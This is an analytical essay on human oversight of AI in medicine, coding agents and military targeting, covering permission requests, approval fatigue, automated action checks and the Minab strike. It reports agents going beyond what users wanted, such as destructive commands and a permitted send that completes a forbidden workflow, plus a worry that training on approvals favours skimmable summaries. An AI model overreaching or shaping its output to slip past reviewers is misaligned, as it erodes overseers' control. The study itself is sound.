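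The trial can't show which of the signals caused the effect. The light also works only if the other models notice the mistake. They may be more likely to detect an error that a researcher has inserted than one that all of them would make. If they all made the same error, a green light would encourage the doctor to accept bad advice. Running three extra models on each case also costs money, though much less than a second doctor.

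Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help doctors catch AI errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. One reason, according to Sánchez, is that many explanations are approximations produced after the prediction and may not reflect how the model reached it. However, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares explanation formats and finds that physicians corrected more of a model's errors when it set out the reasoning behind its diagnosis.

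These results may be compatible, because an explanation that cites a specific finding on the scan gives the doctor something to check, while one that is only fluent gives them another reason to agree. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped more in detection than in open-ended diagnosis because a radiologist can check a flag by looking at the marked spot, whereas checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. If so, explanations are worth having when they make checking quicker, and doctors will need time to check.

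Hospitals could mix old scans with known answers and wrong AI ratings into ordinary work, as researchers do in experiments. This would measure automation bias in the hospital's own staff with its own AI system. The test scans take up reading time, and someone has to keep the planted results out of patients' records. As with the bail judges, a hospital can't learn much about any one person from a few results, so it would do better to pool them for a whole department.

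To preserve skill, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. But in one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. At those rates, doctors who practised on 100 real patients with the AI off would miss every adenoma in about 14 more of them than with it on. Practising on recorded or simulated examinations would avoid this.

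The most radical remedy is to stop combining the doctor's judgment with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to weigh AI predictions properly, cases should go either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol made a similar proposal in an editorial that the radiologists' society RSNA published and summarised (RSNA, 2025). Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes a version in which the AI would handle some scans, radiologists would handle others, and the two would share the rest.

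The following invented figures show how this could beat assistance even where assistance works.

| Cases | AI alone | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (70% of cases) | 98% | 92% | 95% |
| Unclear (30% of cases) | 70% | 85% | 82% |
| All | 89.6% | 89.9% | 91.1% |

A doctor with AI does better overall than either does alone. But the doctor overrules some correct advice in clear cases and follows some wrong advice in unclear ones. Giving clear cases to the AI alone and unclear ones to an unassisted doctor would raise accuracy to 94.1%.

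That result depends on the AI sorting the cases correctly. If it mistakes about 12% of the unclear cases for clear ones, keeps them, and gets them all wrong, the advantage over a doctor with AI disappears. No doctor would see those cases, so the hospital might not notice the errors.

Hospitals have missed serious failures in AI systems even while doctors were still in charge. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors can't easily detect such a problem when they see one alert at a time. A hospital that wants to hand whole cases to an AI system would have to test it on its own patients first, then keep sending a random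 sample of those cases to doctors.

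## Programmers who supervise coding agents

A coding agent is an AI model that reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands until it has finished a task. The programmer who supervises it decides what it should build, whether its plan makes sense, which commands it may run and whether the finished code is good enough. By contrast, a radiologist who works with AI mostly just decides whether to accept its reading of a scan.

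Much of the evidence about these decisions comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and sells a coding agent called Claude Code.

### Six ways to guide an agent

Suppose a programmer wants an agent to add a page to a shop's website where customers can see their past orders. The programmer can guide the work at six points.

| Form of guidance | Example | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|
| First instruction | "Add an order history page, but don't change the payment code" | A goal, with limits set in advance |
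| Review of a plan | The programmer removes a step that would copy all orders to a new database | Approval of the whole approach |
| Permission for one action | The agent asks to install a software package | Approval of a single step |
| Interruption | The programmer stops the agent when it starts redesigning the menu | Override |
| Answer to a question | The agent asks whether to show cancelled orders | Information |
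| Review of finished code | The programmer reads the changes and runs tests | Approval before customers see the page |

Programmers are in the loop when a coding agent must ask their permission for each action. If they turn these requests off, they are on the loop and must interrupt the agent to stop an action that their settings allow. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a compromise called Plan Mode, in which the user edits and approves one plan before the work starts and can still interrupt later. Anthropic introduced it because users sometimes tune out repeated requests during long tasks.

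Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers put most of their effort into the beginning and end of a task. Some kept detailed instruction files and lists of things the agent must never delete, while others used the default settings. They drafted plans with the agent and split large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched the agent work, probably because small jobs finished quickly. Correcting an agent halfway through was also unreliable, and one developer found it better to stop, rewrite the instruction and start again.

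Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company. Agents have since taken on longer tasks, and watching them may have become more common. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 57% reported watching the agent's output and stepping in when needed.

### Who decides what

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and classified each as the user's or Claude's. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

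In a typical session, the user wrote about four instructions, and Claude took around ten actions after each. Claude took about eight actions per instruction when users made most of the execution decisions themselves, and about 16 when users left most of the planning to Claude.

The model also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, as distinct from programming. An accountant who has never written code can be an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice.

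Sessions by more knowledgeable users also succeeded more often. Anthropic's strictest measure of success required evidence such as passing tests, saved work or the user's confirmation. Novices met it in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher met it in 28–33%. Novices achieved at least part of the goal in 77% of sessions, compared with 91–92% for the more knowledgeable users. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A programming background mattered less. In sessions that changed code, people in software jobs met the strictest measure 34% of the time, and people in other jobs met it 29% of the time.

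Knowledge plausibly helps people steer a coding agent, because someone who knows what the result should look like can describe it and notice when something is missing. But the AI model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly could therefore make its user look like a novice. Anthropic compared sessions with similar tasks, which makes it less likely that experts just chose easier work, but the outcome of a session could still have affected its expertise rating.

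### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is the work Claude does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

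Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Part of it may have simpler causes. Users who are asked to approve each action can refuse it then, so they have less need to interrupt. Claude Code also started everyone on manual approval at the time, so some users were changing a setting they had never wanted. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

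People interrupted Claude mostly to improve the work. The most common reason, in 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Wu and colleagues' survey is consistent with this. In it, 65% of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

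Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. This is a good use of the user's attention if the choice depends on what the user wants, but Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask at the right moment.

### Approval fatigue

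Approval fatigue sets in when people have approved so many requests that they stop reading them closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them but only 3% of its requests for permission.

This contrast suggests that people approve requests carelessly, but it doesn't prove it, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Programmers can also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, while a request to run a test is usually fine. The gap shows that people have more to contribute when they review plans, but it doesn't measure how carefully they read either.

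Many people turn the permission requests off, which is better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that the only alternative to frequent requests is often an automated reviewer that users have little or no control over.

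Permission requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves any code inside the script. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), reviewers get the most information from plans and side-by-side views of changed files, and the least from a single line containing a command, which is what most permission requests show.

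### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's alternative to these requests is an automated check by a separate AI model, which blocks proposed actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

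Anthropic compared the automated check with human approval in a coding study, for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. The automated check judged the same commands.

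| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check stopped 89%. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, rather than six. This suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder than average for people to recognise.

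Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered at least 50 requests. The check's performance stayed the same. Each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been faster clickers from the start. Fatigue probably explains at least part of the difference. But even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so more rest would not have solved most of the problem.

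### What the experiment leaves open

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results while announcing the new default. It has an interest in showing that customers can safely let the agent run for longer.

The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so a command to delete a database didn't threaten anything they cared about. A programmer working on their own project might be more careful, and would know things the testers couldn't, such as which folder holds the only copy of a customer's data. The experiment shows that people who click through requests on an unfamiliar project catch very little, but it can't show how much a careful owner would catch.

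It also doesn't report how often the check blocks safe commands. That matters because a check that blocked every command would have stopped all 1,053 dangerous ones but been useless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for an earlier version, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Claude for Anthropic's staff. If that rate still holds and one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 100,000 actions the check would wrongly block about 400 safe ones and correctly block 89 of the 100 dangerous ones. That is probably acceptable, because after a wrong block Claude usually only has to try again.

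The earlier version did worse on real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, missing 17% of them. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Some of the cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people do catch real problems. Anthropic calls the check "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully.

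Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among those that its safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and people who work on live systems, where agents can do more damage, may prefer manual approval.

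Looking only at flagged sessions can also reverse the comparison. If the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones (invented rates), serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions (6.3% of 1%) and 0.072% of all automated ones (2.4% of 3%), making the automated mode slightly worse. Without the real rates, the field data provide only weak support for the experiment.

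### Better permission requests

People judge an agent's request better when it shows them what they need to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor summary totals but no individual invoices. The agent copies the invoices into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks normal, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

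The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided the volunteers among four designs.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
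| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Volunteers with the fullest design refused more safe requests, but they were also better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. Their *d′*, which measures this ability, was about 1.8, compared with 1.3 for those who saw only a short description. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance, and volunteers did equally badly with both when the problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps.

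Even with the short description, these volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the share that Anthropic's testers stopped. Their only task was to judge requests, and half of the requests were unsafe. Working programmers have another job to do and rarely see an unsafe request, so they will probably be less alert.

Approval requests that show more information also take longer to review. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests would take 55 minutes. A programmer won't spend that long on approvals every day, so a tool that makes more detailed requests also needs to make fewer of them.

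Letting people write rules in advance reduces the number of approval requests but may not make the agent safer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that users wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approval of each action or automated review. People had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked.

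### How developers describe their own oversight

Programmers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without looking closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, about half of the developers carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 61% of this group still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code won't always reveal it.

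Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps people who rely heavily on agents both hear about more problems and get more used to approving actions. Developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were more careful about several risky types of action, including destructive commands.

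These habits are self-reported, and approving a familiar command without studying it can be sensible. The survey also didn't cover which actions developers had approved in advance through their settings.

Agents reduced the workload for 83% of developers in the survey, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found similar worries among 21 experienced users of coding agents, 13 of whom were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their understanding of their own code.

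The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed coped by taking shortcuts. They assumed that an agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. Each shortcut saves time but fails predictably. An agent can depart from its plan, for instance, and tests find only the problems that somebody thought to test for. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is probably the worst of the four, because developers rely on it most when they are least able to notice its mistakes.

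Developers disagree about how much freedom an agent should have. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while the type of work explained only 2%. This might make an agent that adapts to its user attractive. Hedwig, an agent built by Shukla and colleagues, uses a developer's approvals and refusals to learn when to ask. In a small test with an invented history of cautious decisions, it asked about all four changes that an AI judge marked as needing a check. Claude Code, given similar preferences as written rules, asked about two of them.

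Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that repeated approval may come from tiredness rather than a settled preference. If a developer approves 20 requests without reading them, an agent that learns from approvals will learn to ask less often just when the developer has stopped paying attention. Salerno and colleagues also want tools to distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent refused permission to delete one file might reasonably try to delete another.

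### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that there is a more basic problem than too many requests. People who use an agent have to do their own job while also following its plan, judging its actions and predicting their consequences. The agent produces text faster than anyone can read it, so users start to skim. Their skills also fade without practice, as Bainbridge warned, so supervising gradually makes them worse at the judgment it requires.

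Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers can use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends it, and these make careful reading less likely. The worry is reasonable, but the researchers don't measure whether this has happened in any real agent.

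The evidence is stronger for declining attention, which Anthropic's experiment supports, than for lasting loss of skill, on which the research on clinicians is mixed. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than new ones, which suggests that at least some of them still watch the agent, but nobody has measured whether their interruptions improve the work.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. Tools can add friction at important moments, for example by having users record their own view before they see the agent's. They can also ask for human approval only on decisions that need it and show related changes together. Employers can monitor the quality of oversight, train people and have them practise without AI, schedule breaks and rotate tasks, and assign approvals to someone who doesn't benefit from granting them.

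Some of these remedies work against each other if applied carelessly. A question that makes someone think before one important approval will be clicked through if it appears 60 times a day, so it makes sense to reduce the number of approvals first. As part of monitoring, employers can plant known errors to see whether people catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. This would give better information than a survey, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge employees.

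One of the three objections they answer is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. This explains why adapting is harder, but experienced users of Claude Code have changed how they supervise it, which suggests that some people do adapt.

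Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but point out that tired people may not read them and that explanations can create misplaced trust. Hossain and colleagues found that better information cut unsafe approvals by more than half, but people still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as agents get better at doing what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this yet, and that training on users' approval can't guarantee it if users approve carelessly. The objection is harder to answer if it claims only that agents may still need oversight, but software could do much of the checking that people do badly. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks as a supplement to human review, but Anthropic's experiment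 suggests that software should do most of the checking for routine commands.

### Which decisions repay human attention

Human review is least useful for routine permission requests. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a person reviews every command in addition to the automated check. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, the person would stop one dangerous command that the check missed in about 175,000 requests. At five seconds per request, that would take more than 240 hours. A careful programmer would do better than the testers but would also need more than five seconds per request.

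Human review is useful for actions that are both serious and hard to undo. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Approval requests for such actions can be rare enough for people to read properly, and the programmer may know something an automated check doesn't, such as that a database with "test" in its name now holds real orders. The request should state what will change and whether anyone can reverse it.

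For less serious actions, being able to undo a mistake is often better than having to approve every step. An agent that edits a separate copy of a website can make mistakes without affecting customers. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, 59% of the answers mentioned clear limits, a visible record of the agent's actions or a way to reverse them.

Planning deserves more of the programmer's attention than any single routine command, because the programmer knows what the shop needs and one correction to a plan can prevent dozens of wrong actions. Questions about what the user wants, such as whether customers should see cancelled orders, deserve the same attention. Interruptions are most useful when the agent has misunderstood the task or has just made several errors, since the model of taking back control suggests that more errors are then likely.

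A good plan doesn't guarantee good code, so the programmer has to check the result. Tests make this quicker, but if the agent misunderstood the task and also wrote the tests, the code and the tests may contain the same mistake. The programmer should therefore decide what the tests must show before the agent starts, and read the code most closely where a failure would be serious or where the tests don't cover it.

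## Military operators and AI-selected targets

Unlike many of a coding agent's mistakes, a missile strike can't be undone, so armed forces usually keep a person in the loop or on the loop when software selects a target. That person can stop a wrong strike only if they have information showing that it is wrong, and their screen often doesn't display it.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies them by speed, height and path. In one mode, the operator must approve each launch (in the loop), while in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it (on the loop). In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units killed three allied airmen.

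On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the battery's crew believed it was heading for them. The battery sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on the Tornado.

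An inquiry by Britain's Ministry of Defence, published in 2004, found that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world, not just those that Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no wider picture of the airspace. They had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado would have changed course and the software would probably have reclassified it.

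On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy Hornet over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the software had reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes what happened in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby. When a missile seemed to be approaching, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired.

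The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review in January 2005. Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The panel traced the shootdowns to poor identification of friendly aircraft, poor information sharing between air-defence units, and a largely automatic way of operating that taught crews to trust the software. Automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in airspace covered by about 60 Patriot batteries. This created millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could kill someone. The panel wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

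Two of the 11 targets that American Patriots engaged (18%) were friendly aircraft. The crew in Kuwait needed to know how often an alarm was false, but they had learned in training only that the system was good.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, studied the human factors in the shootdowns. He concluded that designers had automated the system without thinking enough about what that left for the crew to do. Tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but crews learned to trust it anyway. They practised set drills but got little practice at judging whether a track made sense. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect "fully automated", whatever role the manual gives the operator.

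Hawley's remedy requires a lot of training. To judge a track, a crew needs long practice with ambiguous cases, including many in which the right decision is to hold fire. Telling crews to trust the system less would be easier but dangerous, because a crew that hesitates over a real missile may not get another chance to intercept it.

### What Stanislav Petrov knew

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, correctly told his headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, suggests that people who ask for a human in the loop on nuclear weapons imagine someone like Petrov.

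Petrov had information that the warning software did not use. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He knew the system was new and didn't fully trust it. Ground radar, which was independent of the satellites, showed nothing, although it could not yet have detected missiles at that distance.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the first of these facts mattered. Suppose that on any given night the chance of an American attack is one in 10,000 and the chance of a false alarm is one in 1,000. An alarm is then ten times as likely to be false as real. If only one attack in 100 would start with as few as five missiles, while false alarms usually show only a few, an alarm showing five missiles is about 1,000 times as likely to be false as real.

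The Patriot crew could have reasoned the same way, since many friendly aircraft were flying and Iraq was not known to be firing anti-radiation missiles. But they had about a minute, they believed they were the target, and nobody had trained them to consider how likely such an attack was. Petrov had several minutes and had trained as an engineer. He later said that he had never been certain, and that colleagues with only military training might have reported an attack.

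His story is weak evidence that people generally catch such errors, since it is famous because he was right. An officer who dismissed a real attack on the same reasoning would be remembered very differently. The story does show that a useful overseer needs knowledge from outside the system and enough time to apply it.

### An experiment in nine countries

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how ordinary people use advice on a military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They surveyed 9,000 adults in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as highly competent in some cases and less competent in others. They also measured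 how much each participant knew about AI and had used it.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate their understanding. Reliance on the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task, the person's general trust in AI and how the adviser was described.

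If the same curve applies to soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make some of them rely on it too much. But the experiment compared different people and did not train anyone, so it can't show that a course would have this effect. Its participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake, while officers know more about aircraft and work under pressure. In medical experiments, though, even doctors with AI training followed planted errors.

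### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior US officials said a program called the Maven Smart System helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one screen. It can suggest targets, rank them and help plan the strikes.

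On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts differ slightly. The deaths and the pace of the campaign are well established, but the reasons for the strike are not, because almost everything known about them comes from unnamed officials who spoke to American newspapers.

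The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, lawmakers pressed the Pentagon to release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg's sources said that by October the report had been almost finished for months, but that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the November elections, as relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). O'Connor found that the Pentagon had still not released it on 26 November.

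A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That legal judgment doesn't establish what the software did.

#### Outdated intelligence

The best-supported explanation is outdated intelligence. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that investigators had provisionally held the United States responsible. The school building had once belonged to the military base next door, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still showed it as part of the base. A fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, so part of the data was about ten years old.

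凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reports, adds that commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also describes a missed note and systems that did not exchange data. If this note is what some reports mean by "ignored warnings", the people who planned the strike may never have seen it.

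*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) says that Bloomberg's account of the investigation also lists staffing cuts among the causes. The headline goes further than that account, in which AI is one of several contributing causes.

#### Over-reliance on Maven

Officials told reporters that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. If both statements are accurate, each side assumed someone else was checking the age of the data. The staff would then have made an error of omission, like the students in Skitka's flight simulator.

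Palantir's reply is somewhat at odds with its claims for the product. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) quotes the company's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, as saying that people would remember Iran as the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI. Still, a company can supply excellent software to a customer with a bad database. The investigators would learn more by asking whether anyone had told the staff what Maven did not check.

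Palantir later changed Maven so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making recommendations, according to Bloomberg reporting that Keating cites. This suggests that such a check was technically possible in February. Whether it would have caught this error depends on Maven's access to the 2019 note or recent images.

Reports also differ on how the school became a target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who said in March that people had probably put the compound on a list the military had built up over decades. Bloomberg later reported that Maven recommended the site. Both accounts could be true, because software that ranks an old list will recommend sites that people put on it.

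### The false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that an AI error had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war. According to four unnamed sources cited in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

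The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that commanders treated the report like any other. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and stopped the operation. One source said the episode "almost started a war".

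No official account has confirmed the story. Schuler notes that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Central Command did not immediately answer a request for comment. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying.

Commanders use a report's standard format as a rough sign that an analyst has weighed the sources. If the story is right, nobody had done so here, and the format caused much of the harm by suggesting otherwise. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies crises at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts have always left out where their information came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source.

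People caught this error by going back to the original intelligence. An additional reviewer who read only the finished report would probably have missed it. CNN's sources also said that similar mistakes had happened before and that the military has no common standard for finding them, so it would be rash to assume that someone always checks for them.

### Why approving each strike may add little

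David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. He is probably right, since nothing in the public reports suggests that Maven can launch a strike, but having a person make the final decision did not protect the school.

Approvers mostly see the same data as the machine. If the database wrongly lists a building as a barracks, Maven recommends it as a barracks and the approver checks a strike on a barracks. Their agreement does not confirm the target, because both rely on the same entry. According to Albergotti, human reviewers look over planned targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and normally ask for a computer comparison of old and new images only if they notice something odd. A reviewer with outdated information has little reason to suspect a problem and request the comparison.

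The pace also makes human approval a weaker check. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target, and that this makes meaningful human control increasingly difficult. Keating cites reports by the Israeli magazine *+972* that soldiers in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for an AI system called Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10% of the time. The Israeli military has disputed this description and says its analysts make their own checks.

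A commander can make more time for review by adding people. If each of the 1,000 targets needed half an hour, reviewing them all would take 500 hours, or about 42 reviewers each working one 12-hour shift. That is a small number for a force that size. Most fixed targets were also on lists long before the war. Lack of time is a better excuse for rushing the review of targets that appear during the fighting and may move within minutes.

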